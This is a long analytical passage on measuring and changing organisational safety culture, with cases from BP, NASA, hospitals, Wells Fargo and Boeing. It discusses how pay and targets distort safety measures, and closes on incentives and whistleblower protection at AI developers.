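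An assessment made after a disaster can still be favourable. After the Macondo disaster, BP commissioned a further assessment from Kathleen Sutcliffe, one of the researchers behind the five habits of high-reliability organisations. In 2011 she concluded that BP had succeeded in creating a "well elaborated safety culture", citing how the company reflected on incidents and tried to learn from them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objected that she had not assessed whether BP followed its policies there.

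A fairer investigation would examine similar sites that had no accident. If inspectors find as many bypassed alarms on ten other rigs, bypassing alarms may still be dangerous, but it does not explain why this rig exploded. Investigators could also give the records from before the accident to assessors who do not know which sites had one. This would be difficult with a famous disaster but quite possible with lesser incidents.

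### Whether assessors agree, and who lets them in

Sutcliffe and the board studied the same company after the same accident and reached nearly opposite conclusions. When experts disagree that widely, a single expert's verdict is not a reliable measurement. But they were partly answering different questions, since Sutcliffe gave weight to BP's programmes and its efforts to learn, while the board asked what had happened on one well. If both had reported separately on policies, practice at named sites and staff perceptions, readers could have seen where they actually disagreed.

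It would also help to have two assessors independently rate the same interviews, using criteria they set beforehand, and to publish how often they agreed. That would test whether they were consistent but not whether they were right, because two assessors with the same training could both overlook a blowout risk.

Access is a harder problem, because an assessor usually needs the organisation's consent. Transocean commissioned its own survey, and BP commissioned its own post-accident assessment. A federal law backed the Boeing panel, but its members still signed non-disclosure agreements with Boeing and the FAA. These prevented them from using assistants to search the documents and from publishing anything proprietary. Boeing also arranged the interviews. Readers cannot check how the panel weighed the evidence it left out, though none of this means that Boeing hid anything. Outside evaluators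 at AI developers also need the developer's consent.

Regulators can make an organisation's consent to assessment less voluntary. In 2009 Norway's rail regulator gave the national railway administration a three-year safety authorisation on condition that it improved its safety management, including its safety culture. The administration then hired the assessment company Det Norske Veritas to assess its safety culture, follow the improvement work and repeat the assessment a year and a half later (Rolfsen, 2017, *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*). The administration chose and paid its assessor, but it could not keep its authorisation if it refused to improve.

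A legal right of entry lets an assessor into the building but cannot make anyone talk freely. Boeing employees had doubts about a reporting system that promised them anonymity, and some would have had the same doubts about a panel that the company's lawyers had just briefed them on. An assessor can offer to meet people away from work and refuse to let the company choose whom to interview. It also helps to ask for evidence that does not depend on employees speaking up, such as the dates on overdue repairs or the later careers of people who objected.

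## What happens to declared values in planned culture change

Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Barclays all listed ethics or integrity among their core values in the years before their scandals came out, and Boeing's "enduring values" included integrity, quality and safety. Donald Sull and colleagues give these examples in *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2020). Many companies that have never had a scandal declare the same values, so these examples alone can't show whether declaring values makes a difference. A fair test has to compare a large number of companies, or follow one company through a planned culture change, meaning a programme by management to alter shared values and habits.

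### Whether advertised values go with better results

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) concluded in *The value of corporate culture* that the values large US companies advertise appear irrelevant to how well they perform. But companies whose employees see top managers as trustworthy and ethical perform better.

An earlier version of the article, *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2013), describes how the three economists read the website of every company in the S&P 500 stock index in mid-2011. They found that 85 per cent advertised values, and sorted the 50 most common values into nine families. About 80 per cent of companies advertised a value from the innovation family and 70 per cent one from the integrity family.

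Whether a company advertised integrity had no detectable relationship with its profitability, how often its shareholders sued, or its Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. Customers were more satisfied with companies that advertised integrity, perhaps because the advertising is aimed at them. Otherwise, the advertised values may be empty words, since a company can easily put them on its website.

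The economists measured employees' views with surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. The data covered 679 companies and about 410,000 full-time employees between 2007 and 2011. Employees rated two statements from 1 to 5: "Management's actions match its words" and "Management is honest and ethical in its business practices".

Happy employees may give high marks to everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. Guiso and colleagues treat each answer as a true opinion plus a halo:

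x = x* + h

z = z* + h

A respondent's answer about integrity reflects both their true opinion and a halo that also affects their answers to other questions. If their true opinion on another question has nothing to do with integrity, adjusting for their answer to it removes the halo's influence on the result. The economists tried this with two statements, "This is a physically safe place to work" and "I can be myself around here".

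The link between integrity and market value remained after both adjustments, but its size varied widely. A rise of one standard deviation in integrity (a typical difference between companies) went with a rise in Tobin's q of 0.19 standard deviations after adjusting for the safety question, and 0.47 after adjusting for the other question. The link with profitability was statistically significant only after the second adjustment. Physical safety is also a doubtful thing to adjust for. If a factory's managers promise repairs and never make them, employees will give low marks for both safety and integrity, so adjusting for safety would remove part of a real effect.

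Companies also had to apply to take part, which favours those that care what their employees think. And a profitable company can keep its promises more easily than a struggling one, so good financial results may produce the high marks. Guiso and colleagues acknowledge that only a field experiment could establish what causes what.

### Whether staff see the values their company advertises

The same economists had compared the websites directly with the employee surveys for 197 companies in *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), a preliminary draft. The correlation between advertising safety and employees' scores for safety was −0.01, and the one for integrity was −0.02. The margin of error around the safety figure runs from about −0.15 to 0.13, which rules out anything but a weak relationship.

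According to the draft, some companies, such as BP, may advertise safety to cover up a bad record. That would produce a negative correlation, but the correlation of −0.01 is too close to zero to be evidence of this. The comparison is also rough because the safety family includes health, flexibility and work-life balance, so a software company that advertises flexible hours would count as advertising safety.

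Guiso and colleagues looked at managers' answers separately to check whether managers absorb the official values but fail to pass them on. Managers gave higher scores than other employees (4.36 against 4.20 out of 5 for safety), but their scores were just as unrelated to what the company advertised.

Sull's team instead used Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers anonymously. Of the 531 large organisations in the sample, 444 had published official values. The researchers gave each value more weight when the company listed fewer of them. For example, innovation counted for 25 per cent at Charles Schwab, which lists four values, and 5 per cent at Quicken Loans, which lists 19. The researchers then ranked companies within their industries.

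They measured employees' views by analysing more than 1.2 million reviews. A company's score for each value was the percentage of reviewers who were positive about it, out of those who mentioned it.

The MIT Sloan Management Review article reports "no correlation" between official values and these scores, but its notes list positive, statistically significant correlations for agility, innovation and respect. All nine correlations were very weak, and four were negative. Safety was not among the nine values.

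People choose whether to post employer reviews, and those with a grievance or encouragement from the personnel department may be the most likely to do so. The score also leaves out reviews that don't mention the value. If 40 of 1,000 reviews mention integrity and 30 of those are positive, the company scores 75 per cent for integrity based on 4 per cent of its reviews. These weaknesses add noise, which pushes correlations towards zero. But the institute's surveys went to random samples of employees, about 60 per cent of whom replied, and gave nearly the same result. This makes it less likely that the low correlation is due only to weaknesses in the reviews.

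However, neither comparison shows that declaring a value has no effect, because companies may declare the values they are short of. Deutsche Bank's statement, for example, presents integrity as a way to restore trust lost during the financial crisis. If companies with poor records declare integrity and improve to average, a study that measures them only once will find no correlation between declaring integrity and a company's record. Detecting the improvement requires measurements before and after the declaration.

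An assessor can still use declared values, and the commitments that AI developers publish, as a list of things to check. But a company that advertises safety is no more likely than any other to have employees who think it is safe.

### How often planned culture change succeeds

Managers who want to change a culture often hear that 70 per cent of change programmes fail and that culture change is even harder.

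Robertson, Roberts and Porras (1993) describe how planned change is supposed to work. The programme changes the work setting (formal arrangements, social relations, technology and physical space), the new setting changes how individuals behave, and their behaviour changes the organisation's results. A programme can succeed at one step and fail at the next. The rocket company might train every manager to welcome objections and find that engineers object no more often than before, or the engineers might object more and the company might launch anyway. Any success rate therefore depends on which step the researcher measures.

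*Changing an organisation's culture* (Smith, 2003) summarised 59 change efforts whose objectives included culture change and found a low success rate. Most of them combined culture change with other changes, so it is hard to tell which part failed. People usually cited statistics for successful efforts and opinions for unsuccessful ones, so some of the failures may be programmes that nobody measured.

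The sample is also small. If 12 of 59 programmes succeeded, the rate would be 20 per cent, with a margin of error from about 12 to 32 per cent, even if the 59 were a random sample of all such programmes. Smith's findings about what went with success may be more useful. Success was more likely when programmes monitored progress, had the right people on the project, and were seen as sponsored by middle managers rather than senior executives. Senior executives may sponsor the larger and more difficult programmes, so this doesn't show that their sponsorship does harm.

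The evidence for the 70 per cent figure is even weaker. Hughes (2011), in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?*, traced five published versions of the claim and found no valid and reliable evidence for any of them. One early version came from the consultants Michael Hammer and James Champy, who were writing about reengineering, the redesign of business processes. According to *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?*, a post on the commercial blog StrategyU, they called their estimate "unscientific", and Hammer wrote two years later that reengineering had no inherent success or failure rate.

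Researchers continued to repeat the claim. In the same year and journal as Hughes's article, Burnes and Jackson (2011), in *Success and failure in organizational change*, wrote of "substantial evidence" for a 70 per cent failure rate. They argued that a programme may fail when its values clash with those of the staff. In *Reflections* (2022), Hughes complained that an editorial in *Human Relations* had cited his 2011 article in support of the claim that large changes tend to fail. He asked for a correction, and the journal refused.

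Entrepreneur's *Debunked* points out that consultants have a commercial reason to repeat the figure, because a client who expects to fail is more likely to pay for help. Consultants' survey results differ. McKinsey's *Losing from day one* gives a success rate of about 30 per cent, while Strategy&'s *Culture's role in enabling organizational change* reports that about half of programmes achieve and sustain their goals. Both rely on what respondents say about their own companies.

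Small differences in definition can produce gaps like this one. If 60 per cent of programmes reach their goals and half of those keep the gains, the success rate is 60 per cent when measured in the first year and 30 per cent when measured later. Jones, Firth and colleagues (2019), in *Factors contributing to organizational change success or failure*, note that the literature has no clear definition of a failed change. Hughes doubts that an inherent rate exists, because whether a change counts as a success depends on the setting, when someone asks and whom they ask.

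Hughes is right about the 70 per cent, but people can still evaluate a particular programme if its managers say beforehand what would count as success. If they don't, people can argue afterwards about whether almost any programme worked.

### NASA after the Columbia accident

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email protesting against this decision and citing NASA's safety posters, which read "If it's not safe, say so". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it.

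The official investigation concluded that NASA's culture and organisation had as much to do with the Columbia accident as the foam did. In early 2004 NASA hired a consulting firm, Behavioral Science Technology (BST), for a culture change programme planned to last about three years. Safety was already one of NASA's declared values, so the programme aimed to get people to act on it, above all by making it easier to raise concerns.

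BST began with interviews and an agency-wide baseline survey of staff. Its 2004 report, *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA*, found good relations within work groups but lower scores for communication with superiors and for how far staff felt the organisation supported them. Staff were committed to safety in principle, but many were not fully comfortable raising concerns with management, so asking them only whether they valued safety would not have revealed the problem.

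The firm started at a few sites, including the Glenn and Stennis research centres, where it coached managers and collected feedback on them from the people they worked with. It repeated the survey about six months after the baseline and reported that scores had generally risen.

This is weak evidence that the programme worked. The firm that ran it also measured its effect, and had an interest in a good result. Staff who have just heard managers promise to listen may give better answers for a while, whether or not anyone listens. NASA was also reorganising its engineering and safety offices and preparing the shuttle to fly again, either of which could have raised the scores. A few years of surveys, with later sites as a comparison for earlier ones, might have separated these effects. But Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in April 2005, and the agency ended the three-year contract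 that year, well before it was due to finish.

Outside reviewers could say little about the programme's effect. In 2005, a task group assessing NASA's readiness to fly again judged that the agency had not fully met three of the 15 recommendations required before launch. Seven of the group's members also sharply criticised NASA's leadership and management. When *Discovery* flew that July, a large piece of foam came off its tank but missed the shuttle. NASA put off the next flight for a year.

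Before that next flight, in 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety formally recommended against launching because of the foam. Griffin overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials did not appeal, and the flight went well.

This episode is better evidence than the survey scores because it shows what people did when safety conflicted with the schedule. Two senior officials objected on the record, and the administrator had to explain why he disagreed. In 2003, Rocha had drafted a protest but did not send it. But the officials' objection did not stop the launch. As senior staff whose job is to judge safety, they also had less to fear from objecting than a junior engineer would, and nobody can say whether BST's programme led them to speak up.

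The shuttle's later record can't settle the matter either. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, then flew 22 more without a loss before retiring the fleet in 2011. If the risk had stayed at 2 in 113 per flight, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been (111/113)^22, or about 68 per cent.

### Hospitals that tried to change their culture

Hospitals have far more patients than NASA had launches, so researchers can compare deaths before and after a programme. A review by Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues (2011) for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, looked for studies of strategies to change culture and improve healthcare performance. Its search produced 4,239 records, but only two studies met the criteria, which required a control group or repeated measurements over time. Both reported good results but had a high risk of bias, and only one measured clinical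 outcomes. The reviewers could not identify any effective strategy that hospitals in general could adopt.

The search shows that hospitals had been trying to change their cultures for years with almost no rigorous evidence about how to do it. It does not show that thousands of programmes failed, because most of the 4,239 records would have been irrelevant, as in any broad search.

A later study, Leadership Saves Lives, followed ten US hospitals for two years as they tried to improve their care of heart attack patients. Each hospital formed a team of staff from different departments and ranks, who attended workshops and worked on the hospital's own problems. Curry, Brault and colleagues (2018) report the results in *Influencing organisational culture to improve hospital performance in care of patients with acute myocardial infarction*. They surveyed team members at the start, after 12 months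 and after 24 months, with an average response rate of 88 per cent, and carried out 393 interviews.

The survey covered five aspects of culture, including psychological safety and support from senior managers. Scores rose significantly overall, most clearly for senior managers' support and for the learning environment. Curry and colleagues judged that six hospitals had changed their culture substantially and four had made less progress. The hospitals also adopted more of five practices that earlier research had linked with fewer deaths, such as regular meetings with ambulance crews to review cases. The average rose from 2.4 practices per hospital to 3.9.

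| | Six hospitals with substantial culture change | Four with less progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in heart attack death rate, adjusted for patients' risk | 1.07 percentage points | 0.23 percentage points |

The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.03). This is some of the best evidence that a hospital can deliberately change its culture and that patients benefit, but it has several problems. The survey covered people who took part in the programme, whose view of the hospital may have improved more than their colleagues'. The study had no comparison hospitals outside the programme. And culture may be easier to change in a hospital where care is already improving, in which case the programme would get credit for an improvement already under way.

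The death rates are also harder to interpret than they look because they are three-year averages, for 2011–2014 and 2012–2015, which share two years. If patient numbers were steady, the change in the average is a third of the difference between the oldest year and the newest, so a fall of 1.07 points means that the death rate was about 3.2 points lower in the newest year than in the oldest. For the other four hospitals, the difference between those years is about 0.7 points.

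A fall of 3.2 points is very large when about 14 in every 100 such patients die within a month. The programme began in 2014, so no more than its first year could have affected these figures. A year of workshops seems unlikely to have caused the whole fall. Some of it may be due to chance, or may have begun before the programme. The increase in good practices is easier to credit to the programme, because the teams were working on those practices directly.

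### From an aim to a measurable practice

The hospitals could count the five practices because each described something that people either did or did not do, which "safety first" does not. The MIT Sloan Management Review article recommends translating values into specific behaviour, and cites the biotechnology company Biogen, whose explanation of "pioneering" includes being open about what one does not know. The advice is sensible, but the study did not test whether companies that follow it live up to their values better.

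At the rocket company, turning "safety first" into a measurable practice might take five steps:

1. Name a behaviour. An engineer who doubts that a launch is safe tells the launch manager before the countdown starts, and the manager records an answer.
2. Take a baseline. An outsider asks engineers in confidence about the last five launches. They recall 40 doubts, of which they raised 10.
3. Give it an owner. The chief engineer is responsible for getting doubts raised and answered, and has the authority to delay a launch.
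4. Measure again in the same way. A year later, engineers recall 40 doubts over five launches and say they raised 30.
5. Attach a consequence. A manager who launches without answering a doubt has to explain it to the board, and loses responsibility for launches if it happens again.

Engineers now raise 75 per cent of their doubts, up from 25 per cent, so the log shows three times as many doubts even though the total number has not changed.

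Someone who did not run the programme should repeat the measurement, with enough answers to tell a real change from chance. If the share of engineers who say they could stop a launch rises from 80 to 88 per cent between two random samples of 50, the margin of error on the change is about 14 points, so the rise could be due to which engineers were sampled. Starting the programme in some departments a year before others would also help, because the later departments show what would have happened without it.

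A culture-change programme needs an owner who will keep asking the same questions after the executive who backed it has left. NASA's programme had a baseline, a repeat survey and a contractor to run it, but it ended within months of a change of administrator.

No study has tested these five steps together. A company can use them to find out whether its culture has changed, which is easier than changing it. Employees probably watch the last step most closely. If the launch manager ignores a doubt and still gets his bonus for flying on time, engineers will conclude that the company cares more about the schedule than about resolving doubts.

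## How pay and targets distort safety measures

If a rocket company pays its launch manager a bonus for flying on time, every hour he spends investigating an engineer's doubt makes him less likely to earn it. Pay can also distort the safety measures themselves, because people who lose money when an injury or a doubt is logged have a reason to keep it out of the record.

### When a bonus for one task harms another

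In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out when a bonus of this kind backfires. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Earlier models of pay mostly treated a job as a single task. They give the example of the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

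The model works like this:

1. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for a measured result.
2. The employee puts more time into each task until the next hour costs as much, in fatigue and lost leisure, as it pays.
3. If the tasks compete for time and energy, extra work on the rewarded task makes each hour on the other task more tiring.
4. The other task pays no more than before, so the employee does less of it.

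Employees in this model do some work without a bonus, because they enjoy it up to a point. Suppose a software engineer spends *s* hours a week shipping updates and *c* hours checking them, and that the next hour of each costs her this many dollars:

next hour of shipping = s + c/2 − 30

next hour of checking = c + s/2 − 30

On a fixed salary, she does each task until she would rather not do another hour of it, which happens at 20 hours of each. Now suppose the company pays a bonus for each update, which takes an hour to ship. She ships updates until the bonus no longer makes up for working another hour, but she still stops checking when she would rather not do another hour without extra pay. Suppose also that an update is worth $100 to the company, and that an hour of checking prevents $300 worth of failures.

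| Bonus per update | Hours shipping | Hours checking | Value to the company, before paying the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | $8,000 |
| $7.50 | 30 | 15 | $7,500 |
| $15 | 40 | 10 | $7,000 |

With the $15 bonus, the company sees twice as many updates but has no record of the ten hours of checking it lost. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

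A small bonus for the measured task helps only if

B₁ > B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured task (shipping) and the unmeasured one (checking). C₁₂ is how much an hour of one task makes the next hour of the other more tiring (0.5 here), and C₂₂ is how quickly checking becomes more tiring (1 here). Dividing C₁₂ by C₂₂ gives the checking time lost for each extra hour of shipping, which is half an hour. The bonus therefore makes sense only if an hour of checking is worth less than $200. If the tasks help each other, perhaps because checking old updates teaches her to write better ones, C₁₂ is negative and a bonus for shipping also increases checking.

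Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a more extreme case, in which the work is worthless without the unmeasured task and the worker finds an hour on either task equally tiring. With any bonus for the measured task, the worker would put all their effort into it, so the best bonus is zero, however accurately the employer can measure that task. This may be why so many jobs pay a fixed salary.

The model is about where people direct their effort, but they can also fake the result. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography pupils the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

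Their evidence comes mostly from sales and fast food, which are quite different from safety work. Electronics companies, for example, tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. The warning also applies only where tasks compete for a worker's effort. As a remedy, they suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The software company could pay one engineer a bonus for shipping and another a fixed salary for checking.

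### What BP rewarded at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170, many of them in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed too close to the unit.

In July 2004, managers at BP's Texas City refinery told a visiting executive that its injury rate, the measure they watched most, was the "best ever". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) described the refinery's bonus plan in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). Cutting costs accounted for 50 per cent of the bonus and safety for 10 per cent. In 2003 and 2004 the plan's only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which by definition excludes deaths. Three people died at the refinery in 2004, but their deaths did not affect the rate, and BP raised the site's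 bonuses.

Process safety was getting worse. Leaks and other releases from the equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Maintenance spending had fallen by 41 per cent between 1992 and 1999, mostly under the previous owner, Amoco, and BP then told its refineries to cut costs by another 25 per cent. The refinery's staff made 48,000 safety observations in 2004 under a programme on worker behaviour, but few concerned the equipment or how managers ran it.

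The BP refinery tracked leaks, equipment inspections, tests of relief valves and the share of process safety actions that it completed, but none of these figures affected bonuses. The refinery's process safety manager said that the share of actions completed had counted towards bonuses until 2003, and had fallen since BP took it out of the formula. It was 95 per cent in 2002 and 79 per cent in 2004.

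This is close to an experiment on the effect of a bonus, but it relies on one manager's account, and the refinery's budgets and managers were also changing. An outside panel that reviewed BP's refineries wrote that BP had never included process safety targets in its refining bonus plans, though the panel and the manager may have been referring to different plans. If the manager was right, the bonus had kept people completing actions, or at least marking them as complete.

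Managers also had a good survey from late 2004, when a consulting firm, Telos, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people. Telos reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and found that the refinery recognised and rewarded production and meeting the budget before anything else. Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts. The consultants explained that injuries counted for or against managers while they were in the job, whereas the results of neglected equipment might appear after someone else had taken over.

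A staff survey can give a correct warning, although the surveys on Snorre A and the Deepwater Horizon did not. The refinery's leaders accepted the findings. According to the CSB, senior executives considered stepping in but did not because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that their safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

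Pay alone doesn't explain this, because executives seem to have sincerely believed that a low injury rate meant a safe refinery. Other companies made the same mistake. If so, the bonus plan resulted partly from that belief, though it also gave people a reason not to question it. Even with a different bonus plan, the company would still have had to pay to replace the old equipment.

### What the Baker panel found

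At the CSB's urging, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by the former secretary of state James Baker. Its 11 members examined all five of BP's US refineries through interviews, technical reviews and their own staff survey. They concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of good process safety, and that all five refineries had serious weaknesses.

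These are some of the survey results. The first three rows give the percentage of employees in jobs related to process safety who answered positively, and the last gives the percentage of operators who answered negatively.

| | Toledo | Texas City | Carson | Whiting | Cherry Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refinery's culture encourages raising process safety concerns | 67 | 72 | 86 | 87 | 95 |
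| Workers do bother to report minor incidents and near misses | 56 | 47 | 54 | 62 | 77 |
| Short-term financial goals do not compromise process safety | 54 | 56 | 80 | 69 | 83 |
| Operators who could not challenge managers on process safety without fear | 52 | 43 | 21 | 16 | 14 |

The same company owned all five refineries, but a company average would not have described any of them well. On most of these questions, at least one other refinery scored worse than Texas City. At Carson, 86 per cent said the culture encouraged people to raise concerns, but only 54 per cent thought workers bothered to report minor incidents. A survey that asked only about raising concerns would have made the refinery's incident log look more complete than it was.

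Staff took the survey after the explosion, which may have made some people more critical and others more hopeful. But the panel's interviews and visits were consistent with the survey results. They also led the panel to think that staff at Cherry Point, which had the best scores, might be overconfident. At Cherry Point, 45 per cent of contractors said they could not challenge managers' decisions without fear, compared with 32 per cent at Texas City.

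BP had a confidential hotline, but most of the hourly workers interviewed had never heard of it, and others doubted it was anonymous. Staff at the five refineries used it to raise only two process safety concerns in 2005 and four in the first nine months of 2006.

After the accident, BP cut its chief executive's bonus by 40 per cent, in a year of record profits. Senior refining executives' bonuses were on average 13 per cent lower than those of their peers in other divisions. BP dismissed six people, all hourly workers or low-level supervisors. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel could not conclude from this that BP had truly held its refining managers to account. By then BP was adding better process safety measures to its bonus plans. By 2025 the CSB had closed every recommendation it had made to BP.

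### When rewards for low injury rates hide injuries

Suppose each member of a crew of 20 will get $500 if nobody reports an injury for three months. If a technician sprains her wrist in the last week and reports it, her 19 colleagues will lose a total of $9,500, so she has a reason not to report it.

BP's own staff suspected that some workers at its Texas City refinery were not reporting incidents. After a fire there in 2004, an internal team wrote that the refinery's incentives "may encourage hiding mistakes". The refinery's 2005 safety plan, dated eight days before that year's explosion, warned that the site was not reporting all incidents because people feared the consequences. BP's databases had no record of three of eight earlier incidents involving the vent system that failed in 2005.

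There is less research on rewards and reporting than these warnings suggest. A 2012 review by the US Government Accountability Office found only two studies that had tested whether safety incentives affect injury reporting, and neither found a link. Experts still told the agency that rewards for low injury rates could discourage reporting. In a study published in 2013, Hester Lipscomb and colleagues surveyed about a thousand apprentice carpenters. Injury reporting was about half as common where employers disciplined people who got hurt, but reward programmes made little difference.

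The case against punishment is therefore stronger than the case against rewards. Texas City used both punishment and a bonus. In 2004 its manager announced quicker discipline for breaking rules, and fear of this may have affected people more than the bonus did. The effect of a reward is also hard to detect in these studies, because they depend on workers admitting to injuries they had a reason to hide.

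### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Targets can also make people invent results. The US bank Wells Fargo listed ethics among its values, but it judged branch staff by how many products they sold and aimed for eight per customer. Staff under pressure opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 regulators fined the bank $185 million, and it disclosed that it had dismissed about 5,300 people over the practice. A later review raised the estimate of possibly unauthorised accounts to about 3.5 million.

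The dismissals show that Wells Fargo enforced its declared values to some extent, but it kept its product sales targets for years while dismissing people for cheating to meet them. Employees could lose their jobs at once for selling too little, but for cheating only if the bank found out. The bank dropped the targets soon after the fine and later took back $75 million in pay from two former executives.

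### Boeing's attempt to pay for safety

Boeing tried the opposite approach in March 2024, weeks after an expert panel had noted how little product safety counted in executives' bonuses. Financial results had accounted for 75 per cent of the annual bonus score. In the commercial aircraft division, safety and quality would now account for 60 per cent. The defence and services divisions kept the 75 per cent weight for financial results and based the remaining 25 per cent on safety and quality.

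Paying bonuses for safety even when profits are poor sends Boeing's employees a clearer signal than a new slogan does, because it costs the company money. But its effect depends on what Boeing counts. If the bonus depends on defects that mechanics record, they have a reason to record fewer. Defects that airlines find after delivery would be harder to hide, but they appear later and depend on many people's work.

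Nobody has published evidence that separates the effect of the bonus from that of other changes at Boeing. In 2026 the FAA found that its inspections and Boeing's gave comparable results, which is encouraging, but the agency had also capped production and increased its scrutiny, and Boeing had replaced its chief executive. Boeing could learn more by comparing quality trends in the commercial division with those in the other two, where the bonus changed less, though the divisions differ in other ways.

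### Measures that are hard to game

A measure is harder to game if the people who gain from a good result do not produce the data. At the Texas City refinery, computers recorded the liquid level in the tower every time workers restarted the unit. In the five years before the explosion, the level rose above the measuring instrument's range in more than three quarters of start-ups. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look at the computer records, which were accurate and free to use.

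The share of safety actions completed is easier to game, since a manager can tick a box without doing the work. The CSB found that Texas City staff had ticked off a safety analysis of the trailers without doing a proper one, and had marked an outdated start-up procedure as current. Spot checks make false entries riskier for the manager. If a manager falsely marks 20 of 100 actions as complete and an inspector checks ten at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is about 90 per cent. The inspector has to choose the ten and look at the equipment rather than the form.

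Organisations can also discourage cheating by pairing measures so that manipulating one worsens the other. For example, an organisation could reward a low number of serious errors only if an independent audit shows that staff report most of their errors. Hiding errors would then lower the error count but also the reporting rate on which the reward depends.

Delaying part of a manager's pay is useful where harm takes years to appear. If a refinery manager receives part of her bonus five years later, and only if inspectors find that the equipment has been well maintained, she has less reason to leave repairs to her successor. But she may then lose that money because of problems someone else caused, and will probably want higher pay in return.

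Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that tying pay to a measure can draw effort away from whatever the measure leaves out, even when the measure is accurate and nobody cheats. A salary and enough time may work better than any bonus for tasks such as thinking of a hazard that nobody has listed.

### Equity and deadlines at AI developers

AI developers pay many of their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar claims on the company's value. Equity usually vests over several years, so employees earn it in stages and lose the unvested part if they leave. An engineer with $4 million of equity that vests evenly over four years gives up $2 million if she resigns after two. This gives her a strong reason to stay, and perhaps to avoid an argument that might get her dismissed.

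Equity could make staff more careful, because a disaster would destroy its value, but shareholders bear only part of the harm. Suppose a launch has a 99 per cent chance of raising the company's value by 10 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that reduces it to zero. The expected gain is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 per cent, however many outsiders the disaster would harm.

Launch dates create the same conflict as the bonus for shipping updates. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. A late launch is much easier to see than a problem that testers might have found in a second week.

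No frontier AI developer appears to have published a bonus plan that depends on measures of AI safety, though some may have private plans of this kind. Microsoft, which trains its own models, comes closest. In 2024, after serious breaches of its systems, it tied part of its senior leaders' pay to progress on cybersecurity, a narrower aim than AI safety. An assessor could ask whether the people who test a model receive extra pay when it launches on time, and who decides their pay.

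### Exit agreements and whistleblower protection

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, and that those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

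OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. Within days, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise unless it was mutual.

While agreements like these were in force, public criticism was a poor measure of what former staff thought. If 20 people had left over safety and 19 had signed, outsiders would have heard from only one and could not have told whether the other 19 were silent because they were satisfied or because they had signed.

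Legislators have since tried to make it safer for employees to speak up. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, named whistleblower protection as a key way to make AI developers more transparent. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. The law also bans contracts that prevent such reports.

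Large developers in California must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform directors and officers at least once a quarter. The board therefore gets a regular count of concerns, which is hard to interpret, and a record of what managers did about each one.

SB 53 covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who merely thinks a test was rushed may not qualify, and a contractor may not either. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report that their employer has broken the law.

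The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers a wider group, including contractors, former staff and shareholders. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel and normally respond to a report within three months. People can also go public in some circumstances, for example if the authorities fail to act. No contract can waive these rights. The European Commission opened a channel for reports about AI in November 2025 and said that, from 2 August 2026, the directive would protect people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act.

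The directive protects reports of breaches, so it may not cover a serious doubt about a lawful launch. An employee who suffers retaliation may also have to spend years in court. Neither law changes what her shares are worth if the company launches on time.

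## How size and growth affect a shared culture

Supervisors in the same company can respond differently to safety concerns, even under a single safety policy. If one team of engineers at the rocket company knows that their manager will thank them for raising a doubt, and another knows that theirs will be impatient, the company's average survey score describes neither team. The average also becomes harder to interpret as the company grows, because many of the people who answer this year's survey weren't there last year.

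### Company climate and group climate

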